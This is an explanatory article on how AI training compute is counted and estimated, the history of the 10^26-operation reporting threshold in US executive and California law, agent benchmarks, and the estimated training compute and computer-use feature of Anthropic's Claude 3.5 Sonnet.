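# Agentic AI models of 2024 and 2025 trained below the 10^26 regulatory threshold

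## Training compute, AI agents, and the difference between a threshold and a cap

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. In October 2023, a United States executive order required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the California bills SB 1047 and SB 53 later used the same figure. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes the order as the first real example of such a threshold. President Trump revoked the order on entering office. During 2024 and 2025, developers released a series of AI agents, which are models that take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one, and trained several of the most capable with fewer than 10^26 operations. The strength of these examples as evidence depends partly on how accurately each model's training compute is known,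 since many developers do not publish it.

### Counting operations

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP measures the total number of operations, while FLOP/s measures speed, the number a chip performs each second. News reports often confuse the two, partly because writers use "FLOPs" for either. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one chip would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week and take about 10,000 years to reach 10^26. The executive order made the two measures easier to confuse because its separate reporting rule for computing clusters used operations per second.

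For language models a short formula gives the total to a good approximation:

C ≈ 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values that make up the model), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. *Estimation*, by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of more than 3,700 AI models, explains the factor of six. To process one token, the model performs roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, which adds four.

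Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a good worked example because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) reports both its parameter count (405 billion) and the number of tokens it was trained on (15.6 trillion). Its training compute was therefore C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's own figure and is about 38% of the 10^26 threshold.

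Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters for every token. Many newer models contain groups of parameters called experts and use only a few of these groups at a time. For these models, N in the formula counts only the active parameters, meaning those used for a given token. Training a model with 400 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, takes about a tenth as much compute as training a model that uses all 400 billion on the same data. Headlines usually give the total number of parameters, which is a poor guide to training compute.

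A model's compute total also depends on which training is counted. Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, comes first and has usually taken most of the compute. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators count only pretraining, because fine-tuning, the form of post-training they had in view, typically added about 1% to the total and at most about 14% among the large models they knew of, and because downstream companies repeat it many times on the same model. The European Union's AI Act counts both. The choice matters more for agents than for chatbots because tool use comes from post-training; Meta's team, for example, added it at that stage. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that post-training improvements can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. On those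 estimates, a model pretrained with 2 × 10^25 operations could perform like one trained with 10^26 or more but without those improvements. Their fine-tuning figures date from May 2024, before developers began to devote large amounts of compute to reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which the model practises tasks and learns from its successes.

### Estimating compute from outside

An outsider can apply the formula directly when a developer states a model's parameter count and the amount of training data. Developers state both for many open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

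If the developer discloses its hardware instead, the estimate is the number of chips multiplied by the training time, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed the run achieved. Epoch AI puts that share, called utilisation, at 30 to 50% for large runs. The two methods can agree closely. For Llama 2 70B, an earlier Meta model, Epoch AI gets 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP from 1.72 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation and 8.4 × 10^23 from the formula. Meta's later run used up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each sustaining about 400 trillion operations per second. At that rate, the full cluster would take 67 days without interruptions to reach 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and nearly six months to reach 10^26.

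Even a cost figure alone can help estimate a model's training compute. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024) assumed H100 chips at $2 an hour, each sustaining 800 trillion operations per second, and estimated a cost of about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $69 million for 10^26, before adding a 50% allowance for bugs and other problems. At the speed Meta achieved, 10^26 operations would cost twice as much, about $139 million. So if a chief executive says a model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, that suggests it used fewer than 10^26 operations, but it isn't enough to determine the total.

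Some leading developers disclose neither data nor hardware, so Epoch AI estimates their models' training compute from scores on a range of benchmarks (standard tests). For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score, using models whose training compute is known. It then finds the compute on each curve that corresponds to the score of the model in question, and takes the median across benchmarks. Because better algorithms let newer models reach higher scores with the same compute, a curve fitted to older models would overestimate a new model's compute. Epoch AI therefore fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

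Epoch AI tested this method by hiding known compute values and estimating them from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0.

| Model held out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
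| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 family, smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 family, middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 family, largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

Suppose the method estimates 4 × 10^25, as it roughly does for several leading models of 2024. The true figure would have to be 2.5 times higher to reach 10^26. With an average error, it would be between 1.8 × 10^25 and 8.8 × 10^25, which is still below the threshold. With an error of up to a factor of five, it could be anywhere from 8 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^26. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and are equally likely in either direction, the chance that such a model passed 10^26 is roughly 15%. The chance may be lower in practice, because five of the seven estimates in the table are too high, and the worst underestimate is off by a factor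 of 2.1, too small to put this model over the threshold. But seven estimates from three developers are weak evidence about how often large errors occur. Any one such model is probably below the threshold. The broader claim that capable agents exist below 10^26 is better supported, because open-weight models with published parameters and data can establish it without any curve-fitting.

The method has limits that matter particularly for agents. Epoch AI does not apply it to reasoning models, which spend extra compute while answering, because their scores may relate differently to training compute. It also warns against using these estimates to study how compute relates to benchmark scores, since the estimates are derived from those scores.

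Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 labels each entry "high-precision", "low-precision" or "speculative". "High-precision" mostly applies to models with published parameters and data, but also to a few whose compute was estimated from hardware and company statements. "Low-precision" covers estimates from benchmark scores and reported costs. "Speculative" entries often have no number, only a judgement that the developer's resources and the model's performance imply a run of that size. The list gives no error ranges for these labels. Epoch AI's larger database gives them for a different set of grades, where "confident" means within a factor of 3, "likely" within 10 and "speculative" within 31, each at 90% confidence. Nothing indicates that "speculative" means the same in the list as in the database.

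### What the agent scores measure

An AI agent combines a model with software called a scaffold. The scaffold gives the model a task, runs the commands it writes, returns the results and prompts the model for the next step, over and over. A coding agent uses this loop to read, edit and run software in a real code repository. An agent with computer use works from screenshots and controls a mouse and keyboard. For regulatory purposes, the bar for a working agent is fairly modest. It has to complete real tasks, of a kind people are paid to do, often enough that delegating them is worthwhile. Most of the evidence about which models meet that bar comes from three measures.

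SWE-bench Verified tests how well models repair software. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented it as part of the company's effort to track how far models can act autonomously. The benchmark has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects, each a bug or request that the project's programmers had already resolved. The model gets a written description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code. Tests the model never saw then check that the problem is fixed and that the rest of the code still works. According to Epoch AI, most of the problems would take a human engineer less than an hour.

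SWE-bench Verified has become a less reliable measure of the strongest models. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark), most often tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that all the recent models it tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks, so they had seen some of the benchmark in training. The flaws lower scores, while the exposure in training raises them. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, but it has since estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken as well.

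Passing the tests is also a lower standard than writing code a project would accept. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous autonomous abilities, paid four maintainers of three of the projects to review fixes from models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would not have accepted many of the pull requests (PRs, or proposed code changes) that passed the tests. These problems don't undo the large gains of 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI itself considered the benchmark a strong signal, but they do cast doubt on a gap of three or four points between two models.

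OSWorld, which an academic team released in 2024, tests computer use. It gives the model a virtual desktop with ordinary applications and 369 tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting, and a script checks the state of the machine at the end of each task. People completed about 72% of the tasks in the original study, which provides a baseline for the models' scores.

METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long they take skilled people. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs an agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the time people needed. The horizon is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. An agent with a one-hour horizon therefore succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the agent itself takes.

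All these scores measure a model together with its scaffold. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the scaffold moved SWE-bench Verified results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight Chinese model. The number of attempts also matters. SWE-bench's main leaderboard mixes simple loops with systems that try a problem several times and review the results, and a developer that picks the best of several attempts will report a higher score than one that submits the first. The set of problems varies too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that the published score for GPT-5 covers 477 of the 500 problems, while the score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet covers 489.

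In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits and ran key models again. Their scores rose significantly without any further training. An agent can therefore improve after release while its training compute stays the same, and a rule based only on training compute will not account for the improvement.

### Thresholds and caps

The 10^26 line in the executive order and the California bills was a reporting threshold. A developer that crossed it had to notify, test or publish, but could continue training. A compute cap forbids training above a given level. The two can use the same number, but mistakes have different consequences. If a harmless model exceeds that number, a reporting threshold requires its developer to do some paperwork and testing, while a cap prevents anyone from having the model. If a dangerous model falls below it, a reporting threshold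 gives regulators no early notice, but they can still act under other rules, while a cap gives them no later stage at which to detect the model.

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only as a first filter. Compute correlates with how well a model predicts its data, prediction with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. They want regulators to use compute to decide which models to examine more closely and whether to require a few precautions, then to base any further safeguards on evaluations of the models. By that reasoning, a cap relies too heavily on compute, because it imposes the most drastic measure available based on compute alone.

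The best argument for a cap, from the same paper, is that a developer knows a model's training compute in advance, while nobody can test its capabilities until it exists. Meta's team started with a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and its scaling experiments then pointed to a model of 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, close to what it went on to train. Companies that rent out chips can also verify a customer's usage without seeing the model or its data. For a regulator who thinks certain models should never exist, a crude measure available before training may be more useful than a precise one available only afterwards. The estimation errors described above would matter less to such a regulator, who could ask for the developer's plans, but they matter a good deal to anyone using past models to judge where to set a cap.

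Heim and Koessler add that, other things being equal, stricter requirements should have a higher threshold so that they apply to fewer models. By that reasoning, a cap that bans larger training runs would be set above the 10^26-operation reporting threshold, so it would not have affected any agent trained below that threshold.

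## How the 10^26 figure was chosen and what it was expected to catch

In July 2023, a few months before the executive order, researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft published *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper on how governments might regulate the most capable AI models. An appendix used 10^26 operations as an example of where a regulator could draw a line, but made no definite recommendation. By September 2024 the same number was in the executive order and in a California bill awaiting the governor's signature. Neither text explains why it uses 10^26 rather than another number. The order doesn't cite the white paper, so any borrowing is an inference from the dates and the shared figure.

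### An example in an appendix

Anderljung and colleagues wanted a rule that would let a developer know, before training, whether a planned model fell under regulation. Ideally the rule would pick out models with dangerous capabilities, but nobody had a rigorous way to predict those before training. Training compute was a substitute, since it tracks capability and a developer knows it in advance. Because compute is expensive, a developer who can afford enough to fall under the rule can probably also afford to comply.

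These reasons support a compute threshold, but they would support one at 10^25 or 10^27 just as well. The appendix contains little about where to set it. A footnote estimates that 10^26 operations would cost close to $100 million or more in compute alone, far beyond the reach of the small and academic developers that the proposal was meant to exempt. The paper also judges that no broadly capable model had yet shown sufficiently dangerous capabilities, which suggests a threshold somewhere above the compute used for the models of 2023.

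The appendix uses the figure in two ways. It describes any foundation model (a broadly trained model that people can adapt to many tasks) above 10^26 as potentially dangerous, which commits a regulator to very little. It also gives models below 10^26 a blanket exemption, on the grounds that regulators should exempt models with no reasonable probability of dangerous capabilities. The exemption assumes more, because it treats every model below the threshold as safe enough to ignore.

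Anderljung and colleagues also explained that this bet would get worse with time, because as algorithms improve, a model below a fixed threshold is more likely to be dangerous each year. They suggested lowering the threshold by a formula based on how new models score on standard benchmarks, much as American law adjusts dollar amounts for inflation. Another option was to regulate only models likely to surpass the most capable model that had proved safe. They thought this would be difficult too, since a better algorithm can make a new model more capable than an old one even with less compute and data.

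Open-weight models raised a further problem, because one developer could release a model trained with less than 10^26 operations and another could train it further until the total passed the threshold. The paper suggested addressing this with a few minimal requirements for openly releasing models within one or two orders of magnitude of the threshold, which for a threshold of 10^26 means down to 10^25 or 10^24.

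### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", its term for broadly capable models that could threaten security (Federal Register, 2023). The requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Integer operations counted as well as floating-point ones, so developers could not avoid the rule by training in whole-number arithmetic. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

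The order also required reports on large computing clusters, setting the threshold at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed, or about a month at a more realistic 40% utilisation. Such a cluster would need roughly 100,000 H100 chips, about six times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

Companies training models above 10^26 operations had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the finished model's parameters and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until official testing guidance existed, those results had to cover biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Apart from biological weapons, these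 are mostly things an AI agent would do, so the order already treated autonomous action as a concern in 2023 and required the government to look for it in models above the threshold.

The 10^26 figure was meant to be provisional. It applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions for reporting, which the Secretary was then to update regularly. But the executive order had no formula for lowering the threshold and no test of performance. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a few weeks before xAI and OpenAI released the first public models near or above the threshold. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

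### SB 1047 and the clause on similar performance

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill required developers of "covered models" to write and follow a safety protocol, test the model before release, and be able to shut it down. It barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Wiener took the 10^26 figure in the definition of a covered model from the executive order, but the rest of the definition changed repeatedly.

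| Version (2024) | Compute and cost | Other models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced, February 7 | More than 10^26 operations | Models that perform similarly to a state-of-the-art model |
| Amended, April 16 | More than 10^26 operations | Models likely to match one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024 |
| Amended, June 5 | More than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | None |
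| Committee amendments, June 18 | The same until 2027, then a compute figure chosen by a state body; still over $100 million | Covered models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 further operations |
| Passed, August 29 | The same | The same, if the fine-tuning cost over $10 million |

For its first four months, the bill could also cover models trained below its compute threshold. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) described the performance clause in a summary two weeks after the bill's introduction, and the clause was still there when the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analysed the bill in March. The clause is clearest in the April 16 draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). That draft would have covered a model trained in 2025 with 4 × 10^25 operations if its developer could reasonably expect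 it to do as well on common benchmarks as a 10^26 model from 2024. The performance standard stayed fixed at 2024 while algorithms kept improving, so the compute needed to meet it would have fallen each year. This is close to the declining threshold that Anderljung and colleagues had suggested.

The April draft also contained a version of their other idea. A developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" for a covered model that would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than some model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. The bill could therefore cover a small but strong model and exempt a large but weak one.

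The California Legislature's draft of June 5 removed the performance clause. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, a newsletter from that week, reports the complaint behind the change, which was that the clause could over time bring in smaller models with similar general capability. That description was fair, but people worried about algorithmic progress wanted the clause for that very reason. Later in June, the Assembly's privacy committee also removed the limited duty exemption.

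It is less clear how well the clause would have worked. It compared new models with a model trained in 2024 using 10^26 operations, and no such model was public that year. A developer would have had to guess that model's performance by extrapolating from smaller models, then guess how its own untrained model would compare. Companies with a reason to avoid the bill's requirements could have disputed both guesses. Even so, the clause would have made the developer of a strong model below the threshold consider whether it matched a 10^26 model, which the final bill did not require.

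The $100 million test that replaced it could only narrow the bill, because a model had to pass both the cost and compute tests to be covered. *California Dreamin* (2024), by the law firm Foley, treated the two as roughly equivalent, since 10^26 operations cost about $100 million. But compute was getting cheaper. At Clark's estimate of $69 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26, which becomes the effective threshold. If the price halves, the threshold rises to 2.9 × 10^26. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the law would now weaken over time instead of growing stronger. He also expected the practical effect to be small, because the leading developers would soon spend far more than $100 million on a run.

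Under SB 1047, responsibility for a covered model would have passed from its original developer to whoever fine-tuned it once the fine-tuning reached 3 × 10^25 operations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) doubted that this was the right threshold. The committee's staff noted OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or about 200,000 tokens. For a model with 260 billion active parameters, the formula C ≈ 6ND puts that at about 3 × 10^17 operations, a hundred-millionth of the threshold. The original developer would therefore have been responsible for a very wide range of changes made by other people. According to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, published on the bill's campaign site, Wiener added a condition in August that anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning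 a covered model would have no obligations, and no agency could change that figure.

The bill that the California Legislature passed required the state's Government Operations Agency to issue regulations updating the compute figure by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The threshold would stay at 10^26 until the agency did so. The agency could not lower the $100 million test.

### The forecast behind the number

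In 2023 the obvious point of reference was GPT-4, the best-known model at the time, which OpenAI had released that March. OpenAI has not published its training compute, but the usual outside estimate is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. According to leaked specifications, which the Assembly committee's staff cited but warned might be unreliable, GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens. By the formula, that token count fits the estimate if the model had about 260 billion active parameters. The 10^26 threshold was about five times GPT-4's estimated training compute.

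A fivefold increase was modest by the standards of the time. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI had multiplied its training compute by more than 60 between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Another increase of that size would have put the next model at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, well above the threshold.

People involved with SB 1047 expected something similar. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, on the bill's campaign site, described covered models as substantially more powerful than any that existed. In June 2024, the Assembly committee's staff wrote that the bill applied to models trained with roughly ten times as much computing power as any existing one. This overstated the gap, which was closer to five times for GPT-4 and fell to 2.6 times when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B five weeks later. In September 2024,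 *Regulating the Future*, by the law firm Gibson Dunn, placed the public models just below the threshold and predicted that the next generation would most likely reach it.

The 10^26 threshold was meant to exclude every model then on the market and cover the next generation. This required the leading developers to keep increasing their training compute, and the dangerous abilities to come from that increase. If those abilities came instead from better data, better algorithms or more effective post-training, a developer could produce them while staying below the threshold.

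The Assembly committee's staff thought GPT-4 was unlikely to be capable of critical harm, but they considered it "not unthinkable" that a 10^25 model one day would be, as training data and model designs improved. They also said that 10^26 models might turn out to be harmless, and that in five years it might make no sense to test them rigorously. Their answer to both possibilities was to revise the threshold every year. But the first revised figure was not due until 2027, so even if Newsom had signed the bill, the threshold would probably have stayed at 10^26 through 2024 and 2025, when developers released the first widely used coding agents.

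### Wiener's defence, Hooker's critique and Newsom's veto

Wiener defended the threshold mainly by pointing to the models it exempted. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, an Associated Press story from 2024, quotes his argument that it was a clear way to exempt many models that, on current evidence, "lack the ability to cause critical harm". He said that developers had already tested the existing public models for highly hazardous capabilities and that the bill would not cover them. This was a reasonable case for exempting the models of 2024, but a weaker one for exempting models of 2025 or 2026 that used the same compute with better methods, because nobody had tested those.

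Others in the same story disagreed about how much this mattered. Yacine Jernite, who led policy research at the AI company Hugging Face, thought the metric had been proposed in good faith but was already becoming obsolete as developers did more with smaller models. Anthony Aguirre, who directed the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigned for SB 1047, accepted that the thresholds might not capture quite the right models but thought this was a poor argument for doing nothing. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz had the opposite worry, asking what would happen if curing cancer required a model trained with 10^26 operations. His objection is stronger against a cap on compute than against the bill, which would still have allowed developers to train such a model.

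Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who led the research division of the AI company Cohere, made the most detailed criticism in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that none of the policies justified choosing 10^26 or 10^25 over a smaller or larger number. She was right. The white paper includes reasons for using compute and a rough price for 10^26 operations, but no evidence that danger begins at that level.

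Hooker's main argument was that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. Among her examples is Falcon 180B, which the much smaller Llama 3 8B easily outperformed. Falcon has more than twenty times as many parameters but used only about five times as much training compute, because Meta trained its small model on far more text. Falcon was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which makes about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, against 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama 3 8B. A fivefold reduction in compute in well under a year is a serious problem for a fixed threshold, since it is as large as the gap between GPT-4's training compute and 10^26 FLOP. However, Falcon may have been unusually inefficient, so this comparison should not be taken as the normal pace of progress.

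She also pointed out that training compute leaves out the compute a model uses to answer, which can change its capabilities, and that the rules did not say exactly which operations to count. She proposed a threshold set at a percentile of the models released each year, combined with an index of several measures of risk. A percentile would keep up with the field, but it would lose one of the main advantages of a compute threshold, because a developer starting a training run in January could not know whether its model would be covered without knowing what other companies would release by December. It would also cover the top models of every year, even if none of them was dangerous.

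Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He warned that smaller, specialised models might be "equally or even more dangerous", but gave no example. The executive order had covered one kind of specialised model by setting a lower threshold for biological data, but SB 1047 had no equivalent.

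His other complaint was that the bill covered too much. He wrote that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, without considering whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. His warning about smaller models was a sound criticism of the forecast, but on its own it was an odd reason for a veto. If models below the threshold can be dangerous, the natural response is to lower the threshold or add another test, whereas the veto left models of all sizes without the bill's requirements.

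### The European line and SB 53

The European Union had by then chosen a figure ten times lower. Article 51 of its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its capabilities or its number of users, and can change the figure without a new law.

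GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B both exceed 10^25, so the European rule applied to the kind of model already on the market, while the American threshold excluded all of those. Developers in Europe also could not assume that a model under the threshold was exempt, because regulators can designate smaller models. That power serves some of the same purpose as the clause Wiener deleted, but it takes effect only if regulators decide to use it. The lower threshold covers more models that may be harmless, so the Act lets developers contest the presumption.

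After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, which reported in June 2025. Wiener's SB 53 aimed to implement its recommendations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the bill as much narrower than SB 1047, with a very light touch. Newsom signed it in September 2025. Developers of "frontier models" must publish information about each new model and report serious safety incidents to California, and the largest developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

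SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and sets no threshold for training cost. It does set one for company revenue. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had added a $100 million threshold for a "large developer", and the final law reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law Newsom signed focused on the largest models, as did the bill he had vetoed, and had no separate provision for smaller ones.

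SB 53 makes one change that matters for agents. It counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a developer pretrains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and then uses 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies. This settles one of the ambiguities Hooker criticised and addresses the open-weight problem from the 2023 white paper. If a company took Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25, and added 7 × 10^25 operations of its own, the total of 1.08 × 10^26 would be just over SB 53's threshold. SB 1047's rule on fine-tuning would not have applied, because it covered only modifications to models that were already covered.

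SB 53 still has no equivalent of the performance clause of early 2024, so it does not cover a developer that reaches the same abilities with fewer than 10^26 operations. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition, but only the Legislature can change the threshold. By 2026 the threshold was in dispute again because of a proposal to lower it to 10^25.

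## Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic, an American AI company, sells its Claude models in several sizes, with Haiku the smallest, Sonnet in the middle and Opus above them. It released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, an upgraded version under the same name that October, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Anthropic has not published parameter counts or the amount of training data for any of them, so readers cannot use the formula C ≈ 6ND to estimate their training compute. However, it has made statements about what the models cost to train, which make the case that they fall below 10^26 stronger than it would be with benchmark scores alone.

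### What Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost to train

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a little over a third of the threshold. The estimate is based on benchmark scores, so an error of a factor of two would be normal. In a note on a later model, Epoch AI gives a range of 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The other evidence comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In January 2025, many commentators were contrasting the $6 million that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending on a training run with the billions that American companies supposedly spent. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that this was the wrong comparison. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a mid-sized model that cost "a few $10M's" to train, and declined to be more exact. He also wrote that it was trained 9 to 12 months earlier, or roughly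 February to April 2024.

A cost converts into training compute as follows:

C = (cost ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × top speed × utilisation

The first part gives the number of chip-hours Anthropic could have bought, and multiplying by 3,600 converts them to chip-seconds. Amodei did not say which chips Anthropic used, so the table uses the Nvidia H100 as a stand-in. The H100's top speed is about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise.

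| Cost | Price per chip-hour | Number format | Utilisation | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | $4.00 | 16-bit | 30% | 8.0 × 10^24 |
| $40 million | $2.50 | 16-bit | 40% | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| $50 million | $2.00 | 16-bit | 40% | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| $80 million | $2.00 | 16-bit | 50% | 7.1 × 10^25 |
| $80 million | $2.00 | 8-bit | 50% | 1.4 × 10^26 |

Only the last row exceeds 10^26, and it does so only if every assumption favors a high estimate. It assumes a cost of $80 million, which is a generous reading of "a few" tens of millions, and training mainly in 8-bit arithmetic, which few developers had done for a large model by early 2024. The third row uses more ordinary assumptions and matches Epoch AI's estimate. The match is some evidence for the figure, because one estimate comes from benchmark scores and the other from a statement about cost.

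Amodei had a reason to give a low number, because a low training cost for Sonnet supported his argument that DeepSeek's costs were in line with the normal fall in the price of training. But a run of 10^26 operations would have cost about $140 million on the third row's assumptions, so he would have had to understate the cost by a factor of two or three to hide one. His figure seems to cover only the training of this one model, since he separates that from a company's much larger spending on research and on models that it never releases. A compute cap that applied to each model separately would not limit most of that spending.

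Amodei also denied that Anthropic had used a larger or more expensive model in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*, the rumour was that an unreleased model, Claude 3.5 Opus, had written training data for Sonnet. The denial matters for the argument about caps. If a model above 10^26 had helped train Sonnet, a cap at 10^26 would have blocked that model and perhaps Sonnet too, even though Sonnet's own total was well below the cap. If Amodei's account is right, Anthropic could have trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet even if all larger models had been illegal.

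### Computer use

On October 22, 2024, Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a feature called computer use. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) describes the model as the first leading one to offer computer use in public beta. Earlier agents mostly worked through tools programmers had built for them, such as a search function or a way to run code. With computer use, a model could in principle operate any program made for people.

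The programmer Simon Willison (2024) explained on the day of the launch, in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability*, that the developer supplies the computer. The developer's software sends the model an instruction and a screenshot. The model replies with an action, such as moving the cursor to a point, clicking or typing text. The software carries out the action and sends back a new screenshot, and the loop repeats until the model stops or reaches its step limit.

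To click a button, the model has to work out the button's position on the screen in pixels. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* reports that training the model to count pixels accurately was critical. The company trained it on only a few simple programs, including a calculator and a text editor, with no internet access, and was surprised at how quickly the skill carried over to other software. Anthropic gives no compute figure for this stage, but it said computer use mainly made it easier for the model to apply abilities it already had, which suggests that the most compute-intensive part of the training was already complete.

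In Anthropic's tests on OSWorld, the model completed 55 of the 369 tasks (14.9%) when given only screenshots and up to 15 steps per task. The next best system that worked from screenshots completed just under 8%. Anthropic then improved the prompt and allowed up to 50 steps, which raised the score to 81 tasks (22%) with no further training. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* breaks the results down by type of task.

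| Type of task | 15 steps | 50 steps | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 54.2% | 41.7% | 75.0% |
| Office programs | 7.7% | 17.9% | 71.8% |
| Everyday programs | 16.7% | 24.4% | 70.5% |
| Professional programs | 24.5% | 40.8% | 73.5% |
| Several programs in one task | 7.9% | 10.9% | 73.3% |
| All tasks | 14.9% | 22.0% | 72.4% |

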